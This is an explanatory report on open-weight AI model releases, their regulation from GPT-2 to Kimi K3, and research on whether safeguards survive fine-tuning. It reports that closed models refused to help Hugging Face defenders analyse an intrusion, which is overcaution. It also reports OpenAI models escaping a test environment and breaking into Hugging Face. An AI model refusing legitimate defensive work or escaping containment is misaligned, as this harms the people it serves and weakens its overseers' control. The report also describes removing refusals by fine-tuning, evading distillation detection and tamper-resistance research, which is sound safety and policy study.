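# Regulatory scrutiny of open-weight AI model releases and its consequences for frontier safety

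## What publishing a model's weights means

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together they determine its behaviour, so anyone who has them has a working copy of the model. Users can access a closed model only by sending requests to a service run by its developer or a partner, which returns the answers and keeps the weights on its own computers.

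The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on advanced AI, with guidance from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It discusses whether some open-weight models need stricter rules than closed ones, such as more rigorous testing before release, or deserve exemptions, for instance from reporting duties. The question matters more as open-weight models approach the level of frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which had scored close to Western frontier models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

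### What is in the files

A language model such as K3 works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. Most of the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The model then produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and starts again. During training, software compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this an enormous number of times. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the developer has a set of files containing them.

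A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single multiplication or addition. Laws often measure a model's size by the total number of FLOP used to train it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, weights), of which 104 billion are active at a time, according to NVIDIA (2026). If each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition, producing one token takes about 208 billion FLOP, not counting some of the work of looking back over a long text. Training repeats a heavier version of this calculation over the whole training set, which is why it is so expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the resulting model without having to spend that money.

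### What a downloader can do

The simplest use of published weights is to run the model on one's own or rented machines, without sending requests to the developer. The software needed to do this tends to be available quickly. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced one program for running K3 and another for training it further on the day the weights were released. LMSYS prepared both with Moonshot and the chip maker NVIDIA.

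Someone who downloads the weights can also record every intermediate number as the model runs, change one, and see how the answer changes, whereas a hosted service mostly returns finished text. They can test the model as often as they like without asking permission. When more people examine a model, someone is more likely to find a flaw, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed, and an attacker may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

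Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. It lets a small team build a model that writes well in a minority language or drafts medical notes in a hospital's preferred format, at a fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning is also one way to remove a model's safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop it from helping with harm. These include refusals that the developer trained into the weights, as well as filters and monitoring around the model.

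Finally, anyone who downloads the files can share them, with or without changes. A licence may set conditions on sharing and other uses, but the developer can enforce it only through the courts, and only against people it can identify and sue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

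The hardware needed to run open-weight models varies a great deal. Two models that OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025 are at the small end. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*, gpt-oss-20b runs on a home computer with 16 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-120b runs on a single graphics chip with 80 GB.

K3, by contrast, takes up at least 1.4 terabytes, because it has 2.8 trillion weights and Moonshot stores most of them in about four bits, or half a byte, each. The whole model has to be in fast memory even though only part of it is active at any moment. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a report by an outside user, describes running the model on two servers with eight NVIDIA H200 chips each. The weights took up 102.75 GB on every chip, or about 1.64 of the roughly 2.26 terabytes available. NVIDIA tested the model on eight of its newer GB300 chips.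 Moonshot recommends linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, but the outside user got the model working with 16.

Changing a model takes more memory than running it. Spheron, a company with an interest in selling computing time, gives a rule of thumb that light fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, needs about 1.5 times the memory of running the model, and full fine-tuning about four times. Since running K3 takes the 1.64 terabytes given above, light fine-tuning would need roughly 2.5 terabytes, or at least 18 H200 chips, and full fine-tuning roughly 6.6 terabytes, or at least 47. These are a vendor's estimates, and a real project could differ. A mid-sized company or a university with a budget for rented servers could plausibly do even full fine-tuning, and so could a well-funded criminal group.

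Most K3 users will therefore access the model through somebody else's servers. NVIDIA, for example, offers it as a trial service under its own terms. A host can monitor and exclude its own customers, but it cannot control anyone who runs a separate copy. NVIDIA's terms leave it to the user to add guardrails.

### From private models to open source

"Open" and "closed" each cover several levels of access to a model. The table below simplifies Bengio and colleagues' table and uses mostly newer examples.

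| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted service | Send requests and receive answers | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| Hosted service with customisation | Build a custom version that stays on the provider's servers | Amazon's Nova models, through Nova Forge |
| Published weights | Download, run, inspect, fine-tune and copy the model | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
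| Full open source | All of that, and study or repeat the training with the code and data | Apertus (a Swiss consortium) |

Flamingo is an old model. Current models that developers keep entirely internal are hard to name because outsiders may not know they exist.

When customers customise a model on the provider's servers, the resulting model stays there. This is easy to confuse with publication, because in both cases the customer ends up with a model of their own. Amazon's Nova Forge lets customers build custom models for $100,000 a year, but eWeek's *Here's Everything AWS Announced at re:Invent 2025* (2025) notes that these models are locked to Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service. Amazon can therefore still cut a customer off.

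People often call models like K3 "open source", but the term usually overstates how open they are. In ordinary software, it means that anyone can read, change and redistribute the full source code under a permissive licence. An open-source AI model is one whose developer releases the weights, code, training data and documentation on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose, though experts still disagree about the details. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, asks in its AI definition for the full code but accepts a detailed account of the training data in place of the data itself. K3 does not meet even that definition. Moonshot published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure along with the weights, which is more than many developers do, but it has not disclosed the training data or how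 it collected them.

Those missing pieces matter a lot for reproducing a result or tracing where a bias came from, but hardly matter for misuse. Özcan and colleagues argue that access to the weights allows someone to repurpose a model, and so policy has to deal with the weights first. By releasing the weights, a developer can give up nearly all control over a model while revealing very little about how it was made.

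### What the developer gives up

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can do the following:

- watch how people use the model, and notice the customer who keeps asking about pathogens or other people's networks;
- close that customer's account, or refuse service to a whole country;
- screen requests and answers with filters that sit outside the model;
- fix a weak safeguard once, for every user at the same time;
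- withdraw the model altogether.

A developer's controls on its hosted service don't apply to downloaded copies of the model. Moonshot can still police its own hosted version of K3, but anyone it excludes can run the same model elsewhere. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so downloaded copies include them. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's machines, so a downloader who wants them has to build them.

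In June 2026, the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, days after the company announced them. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes the company's account of the order, which cited national security, and Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) adds that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Whether or not the order was excessive, Anthropic was able to carry it out because it controlled access to both models. A similar order about K3 could restrict access through Moonshot's service and any host willing to comply, but copies on private servers would keep running.

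Users can get around a hosted model's safeguards, as they apparently did with Fable 5 shortly after its release, according to Stratechery. The developer can then tighten the filter, suspend the account or take the model down while engineers work on the problem. Once the weights are published, the developer can release a better version but can only hope that people switch. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) quotes the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, who explains that a user can alter a model in private and keep using an old version even after the developer has discovered a serious vulnerability. Companies that have built the model into their own products have the same flaw in those products, and the developer cannot make them update.

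The loss is permanent because copies spread quickly. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, showed 410,100 downloads of GLM-5.3 from the hosting platform Hugging Face within days of its release by the Chinese company Z.ai in September 2026. The figure doesn't show how many people downloaded the model, since one company's servers may account for many of the downloads. Anyone trying to recall the model would still have to find every copy, including those people had renamed, modified or moved to an offline disk.

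Hugging Face and similar platforms can delist a model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual bad actors, who will often give up when the download link no longer works. It does little against a determined one, who needs only a single surviving copy. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones partly because the weights "cannot be withdrawn" after release. Amodei has a commercial interest in closed models, but defenders of open release do not seriously dispute this point.

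A closed model can also end up beyond its developer's control if someone steals its weights. The stolen model would probably be more capable than an open-weight one, since closed models are ahead on average. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that current security would stop the best-resourced attackers.

### What publication gives in return

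Many of the benefits also come from the developer's loss of control. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records or client files to a third party. It can keep using the version it has tested, and no supplier can raise the price or retire the model. Users usually pay only for computing, which opens the field to researchers and companies that could not afford to train a leading model, including those in poorer countries. Outside scientists can also examine the model without its developer's permission.

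Publication also puts pressure on the companies that sell access to closed models. In July 2026 more than 20 companies, including Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models, arguing that a ban would leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. They stand to benefit, as GZERO Media points out, because open models create demand for their cloud services and chips. Anthropic declined to sign the letter, but in his statement for the company Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

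## How open releases came under scrutiny, 2019 to 2026

The first prominent dispute over publishing weights began in February 2019, when OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2 and refused to publish the full version. The language model had 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, but OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It chose a staged release, widening access step by step and gathering evidence at each step before taking the next. It immediately published a version with 124 million weights, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

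Governments took little notice of GPT-2's staged release, and many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the model's danger. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates undercut the plan by training and publishing their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. A staged release delays access only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model, which took six months with GPT-2.

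### From a leak to an executive order

In February 2023 Meta tried a different kind of caution, offering the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files publicly. A team at Stanford University then showed that outsiders could build on the models cheaply. For under $600 in total, it had one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and three years later US officials were threatening sanctions over it.

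In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had weighed the risks of fraud, malware and harassment before releasing LLaMA. The next month Meta released LLaMA's successor more openly, letting the public, including most businesses, download it.

By October 2023, when President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI, ChatGPT had made AI a political subject and officials were worried about more serious harms than spam. The order covered models that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the government who held the weights, how it protected them and how the model had done in safety tests. The order did not restrict the publication of weights, but it directed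 the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights and report back within 270 days.

The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet. Its July 2024 report looked at marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open-weight models of the day or to rule out restricting later ones. It therefore advised the government to collect evidence about what models could do and how people misused them, choose in advance the indicators that would signal a growing danger, and be ready to act on them, if necessary by limiting access to weights. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* notes that a policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani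 at Stanford had reached a compatible conclusion in December 2023.

This advice was sensible if the government intended to keep monitoring open-weight models. But NTIA could not bind anyone, and the executive order that had commissioned its report was revoked less than six months after the report was published.

### California's attempt

California's legislature tried to settle by law a question NTIA had left open. Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

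The bill posed a particular problem for open-weight developers. Its shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's own control, since nobody could have met a broader one. But its duty of care extended to versions that other people had fine-tuned, unless they had spent more than $10 million and a great deal of computing power on the changes. A developer that published its weights would have had to consider what a stranger could do to them with a modest budget. Supporters thought this was the right question to ask before a release that could not be undone. Opponents, including Meta, thought it would make publishing a large model too legally risky for anyone to try.

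Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill ignored where and how people used a model.

### DeepSeek changes the subject

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. The same day the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model of that kind. A week later NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether leading models needed so many of its chips.

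R1, the model that alarmed Washington most, lends some support to Newsom's point about size, because neither Biden's order nor the California bill would have covered it. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model with 37 billion active weights, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per active weight per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold in both the order and the bill.

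The alarm over DeepSeek was mostly about China. Several governments barred its app from official devices because it sent users' data to Chinese servers, which doesn't happen when people run the weights on their own machines. Hawley introduced a bill to cut off trade in AI technology with China. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which its terms of service forbid.

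The Trump administration supported open-weight models but considered measures against Chinese ones. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open-weight models on the grounds that they helped start-ups and researchers and that American ones could become the world's standard. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer. Axios, as quoted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, reported that the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese models that summer. The White House also considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

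In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, which it had at first withheld over concerns about spam. The new models were far more capable, and OpenAI had postponed them for extra safety tests. It released them partly to compete with China, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented them as a way to have the world build on American technology.

### The twelve days of Kimi K3

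American companies and officials had been accusing Chinese companies of distillation for months by the time Moonshot announced K3. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports Anthropic's estimate that they had used more than 24,000 fake accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. The White House made a similar accusation in a memo on 23 April, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). That month the State Department told its embassies to publicise the alleged theft and named Moonshot among the companies it accused, according to Quartz (2026).

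Officials also considered penalising DeepSeek by adding it to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

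Moonshot announced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July. It first offered K3 only through its own service and promised to release the weights on 27 July, so most of the dispute took place before anyone could download them. In blind tests run by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which produces the parts of a website that visitors see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Within days, reports emerged that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* describes.

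On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the United States could sanction foreign companies for stealing American models. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. He described an internal platform that switched quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with NVIDIA's GB300 chips, whose export to China the United States restricts, and had used more of them in Thailand.

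Kratsios distinguished this from distillation in general, which he called vital to open innovation when developers use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests the distinction could allow action against Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models as a whole. Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would "be on the table" when covert copying became theft.

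American companies that use or profit from open models were alarmed. On 22 July, nearly 200 start-ups wrote to Trump asking him not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and not to confuse ordinary distillation with misappropriation. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do, signed over the following weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. A later version of the letter lists more than 250 signatories, including Amazon.

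On 27 July Moonshot published the weights as promised. By the end of the month the administration had neither imposed sanctions on the company nor added it to the Entity List. A White House order from June still asked developers only for voluntary early access to their most capable models.

### How good the distillation evidence is

A developer can distil a more capable model through its public service by sending it many questions, saving the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. The weights stay on the servers of the company that offers the service. That company can see the requests, so a developer doing this against its terms has to spread them over many accounts.

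Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 had learned from Fable's outputs. Bessent said that US authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, meaning traces that reveal where text came from. The public evidence about K3 itself was more limited. Users shared a screenshot in which it called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a notable share of its answers, according to The Insider. That suggests Claude's text was in the training data, but it doesn't show how the text got there, since people post Claude's answers widely online.

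Moonshot had denied the claim before Kratsios made it. On 21 July its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said that K3's gains came from original work on the model's architecture, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). He also named a new training method that he said could get as much out of 20 trillion tokens as others get out of 40 trillion. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation on 27 July, saying that the Americans had no evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

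Sceptics of the claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable favoured an argument about timing. Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him along with researchers who objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The dates don't settle the question, because Anthropic had first released Fable in June, before the US government made it suspend foreign access, so there was an earlier chance to collect answers. A developer can also add distilled answers late in training. Anthropic's complaint in February, which attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, concerned older Claude models (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of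 stealing US technology*).

Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total about 34 billion tokens, less than 0.2 per cent of the 20 trillion in Huang's example. They could not have replaced the bulk of K3's training, but they could have helped considerably with fine-tuning, where a small number of good examples has a large effect, as the Stanford team found with 52,000.

According to Interconnects, distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Its publisher later signed the industry letter and so is not neutral, but others with less reason to defend Moonshot largely agreed. Dean Ball of OpenAI criticised K3 on economic grounds but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance, according to 李. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) argued that the gap between K3 and the best American models was too narrow for distillation alone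 to explain, and pointed to the talent and resources going into Chinese AI. Most likely, K3 learned something from Claude but got most of its ability elsewhere, and the specific charge about Fable remains unproven.

### Which of these worries concern safety

Misuse is a safety concern whoever built the model, and it was the worry behind the caution over GPT-2 and much of Biden's order. If an American company had trained K3 from scratch, on data it had the right to use, and then published the weights, officials would have had no theft to complain about and no Chinese rival to fear, but anyone who wanted to use the model to break into a hospital's network would have had the same tool.

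Loss of human control is also a safety concern, because a model that began acting against its operators' wishes would be harder to stop if its weights were public. But closed models can escape control as well. On 21 July, during the K3 dispute, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face used a freely downloadable Chinese model while containing the intrusion, because the top American closed models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and would not analyse the evidence.

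Without K3's training data, outsiders cannot settle the distillation question. The secrecy also affects safety indirectly, because outsiders find it harder to check whether the developer left out dangerous material or planted hidden behaviour. Closed developers keep their training data secret too, so this is a poor reason to single out open releases.

Disputes over commercial copying are about contracts and property. A distilled model is no more dangerous than an equally capable one trained without copying, although distillation may bring that capability sooner. Some of the hostility to K3 was more directly about money. Ball's complaint, as Interconnects explains it, was that good free models cut the profits closed laboratories need to pay for the next generation. That may be true, but it is a concern about investment rather than safety.

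Rivalry with China raises national security questions, but few of them depend on whether model weights are public. Amodei, who is very worried about authoritarian governments overtaking the United States, wrote in his Anthropic statement that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military. He also argued that banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wanted limits on chip sales, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

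On 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that evaluate advanced models, published a joint assessment of K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Axios, they found K3 significantly weaker at this than other frontier models.

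## Whether safeguards last once the weights are public

People who download an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals quickly and cheaply, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) document in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves and survive deliberate changes to them. Researchers have tried to build such protection by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, and by training the finished model to resist later changes.

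### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer then trains it more briefly on examples of how to behave, including requests it should decline. This later stage teaches the model to refuse questions about nerve agents but leaves most of its knowledge of chemistry intact, so someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach it chemistry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that safety training is often only a "wrapper" around abilities that remain.

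An experiment with harmless text supports this explanation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suppressed models' knowledge of certain biology after pretraining, then trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The suppression soon stopped working. Since the articles were not about that biology, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. A company that fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can therefore weaken its safeguards by accident, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often don't detect the change.

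The size of the largest models offers some protection, since few individuals could afford the hardware to fine-tune Kimi K3. But one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

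### Leaving dangerous material out

Removing a model's safeguards can't expose knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in which documents the researchers had removed from the training data. The researchers aimed to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. To avoid handling anything truly dangerous, they measured this knowledge with exam questions on neighbouring subjects, such as how flu viruses change when they spread between mammals.

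The researchers began with a list of keywords drawn from 24,453 papers on those subjects, and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in the final stage. In the gentler version, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage, and only 4.96 per cent of that stage's documents were removed. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. It also removed many harmless documents, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

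The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one in tests of unrelated knowledge. On the target subjects, they did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about those subjects. Each step updates the weights once, after a small batch of examples. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier defences, which other researchers had added after pretraining, failed within a few hundred steps at most.

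Ten thousand steps amount to 305 million tokens, only about 0.06 per cent of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of undoing the filter at less than $100 of computing, provided the attacker already has suitable text.

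Finding the text may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology papers they used came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and that a collection of truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, are less sure that finding the text would delay an attacker.

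Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the filtered data is easy to find. Their models predict protein sequences instead of words, and biologists use such models to work out what a mutation will do. The team removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. Training on the missing sequences, which come from a standard public database, then restored almost all of the lost ability. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost between $47 and $79. Filtering seems to protect a model only to the extent that the missing data is hard to find.

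#### Where the filter failed

O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models an open-book exam of 1,000 questions, each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, which matters because many people now connect models to search engines, so a model that lacks a fact can often look it up. Circuit breaking, a technique applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, made the models worse at using the abstracts. But none of the defences withstood further training combined with access to the abstracts.

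O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if it finds the information by searching, because a person could do the same. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a plan that draws on dozens of papers, because someone has to know which ones matter. A model without background in the subject might also search badly, as a novice does. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

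*Deep Ignorance* also tried to teach the models false biology by adding papers to the training data that another model had rewritten to include errors. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often increased the models' knowledge of the subject.

#### Newer attempts

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a different addition to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20 per cent of all tokens. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. With a model of about 1 billion weights, an attacker had to train it on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered model, against 0.10 million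 with filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about 0.01 per cent of the original training data.

The 0.10 million tokens for filtering alone is far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues asked exam questions about a different subject. A durability figure means little without knowing which test produced it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that missing knowledge explains why the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted tampering, because the filtered model's advantage disappeared in some short test runs. They limit that conclusion to those runs.

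Another approach confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, so the developer can delete it before publication. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run would produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated the approach only at small scale.

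Scale is a problem for all of this evidence. K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Maiwald and colleagues and Glarou and Jaggi offer some reason for optimism, since both groups found that their largest models took the most work to restore. But Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering didn't work for gpt-oss, OpenAI's much larger open-weight release. They can't say exactly why filtering works in one model and fails in another, partly because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

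Developers also have to filter the data before training. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed too much, and may then have to start again. A regulator who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model and asks for better filtering is in effect asking for a new model.

### Training a finished model to resist changes

Protecting a model after pretraining would be much more convenient. Some methods, like circuit breaking, try to make dangerous knowledge unusable. In others, the developer repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning and adjusts the weights to make such attacks less effective.

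The teams that invent these defences often report that they withstand hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other teams test them. One step can cover several examples, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. Several hundred steps is still very little work for an attacker, and the defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

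Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench*. The safeguards failed in all 21, including five versions of one model that researchers had specially hardened. The team tested the weights those researchers had published, so errors in recreating the defences cannot explain those five failures. Every model could reach more than 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test.

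Attackers have an advantage because a developer has to settle on a defence before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods train against only a narrow range of attacks. Attackers can try others, including techniques nobody had thought of at the time of release, and they can keep trying on their own machines for as long as they like. For the same reason, passing a durability test shows only that a model resists the attacks the testers tried, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own results.

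### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works best on precise facts found in a small share of the documents, such as much of the knowledge about dangerous pathogens. It works poorly on general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, because a model can learn those from almost any part of the data. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

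Skill at cyberattacks is hard to separate out this way. To break into a network, a model has to read code, notice a mistake, write a program that exploits it and correct that program when it fails. It can learn nearly all of this from ordinary programming. A filter could remove published descriptions of past attacks, but a model that programs well might work out much of what was missing. Defenders also have to find a mistake before they can repair it. The Chinese model that Hugging Face used against the July intrusion would have been little help if it had understood nothing about attacks.

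Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest how much useful ability a model might lose because of the overlap. They measured loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting correct answers. With filtering alone, loss at the largest model size rose by 1.27 in medicine, the subject they wanted to remove, and by only 0.03 across a broad range of other subjects. In biology, medicine's closest neighbour, it rose by 0.44, about a third as much as in medicine. Hacking's closest neighbour is programming, one of the main reasons people use these models, so Chinese developers that try to reduce a model's cyber abilities before release face the same difficulty.

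Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can work for cyber skills, and nobody has shown that it cannot. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They call filtering hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, but still consider it safer than relying on today's later-stage safeguards. Such information exists in biology, too. The exam in *Deep Ignorance* covers viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy, so a thorough filter would make a model less useful to some medical researchers. That loss is probably acceptable for a general-purpose model, but making it a poor programmer would not be, at least for most developers.

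### What a regulator can assume

A regulator judging a release should assume that anyone willing to alter a published model, or to download a copy someone else has altered, can use all of its capabilities. Even some open-weight developers accept this. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models. It calls for testing an open-weight model in its worst-case form before release, based on what a well-resourced group could extract from it through fine-tuning.

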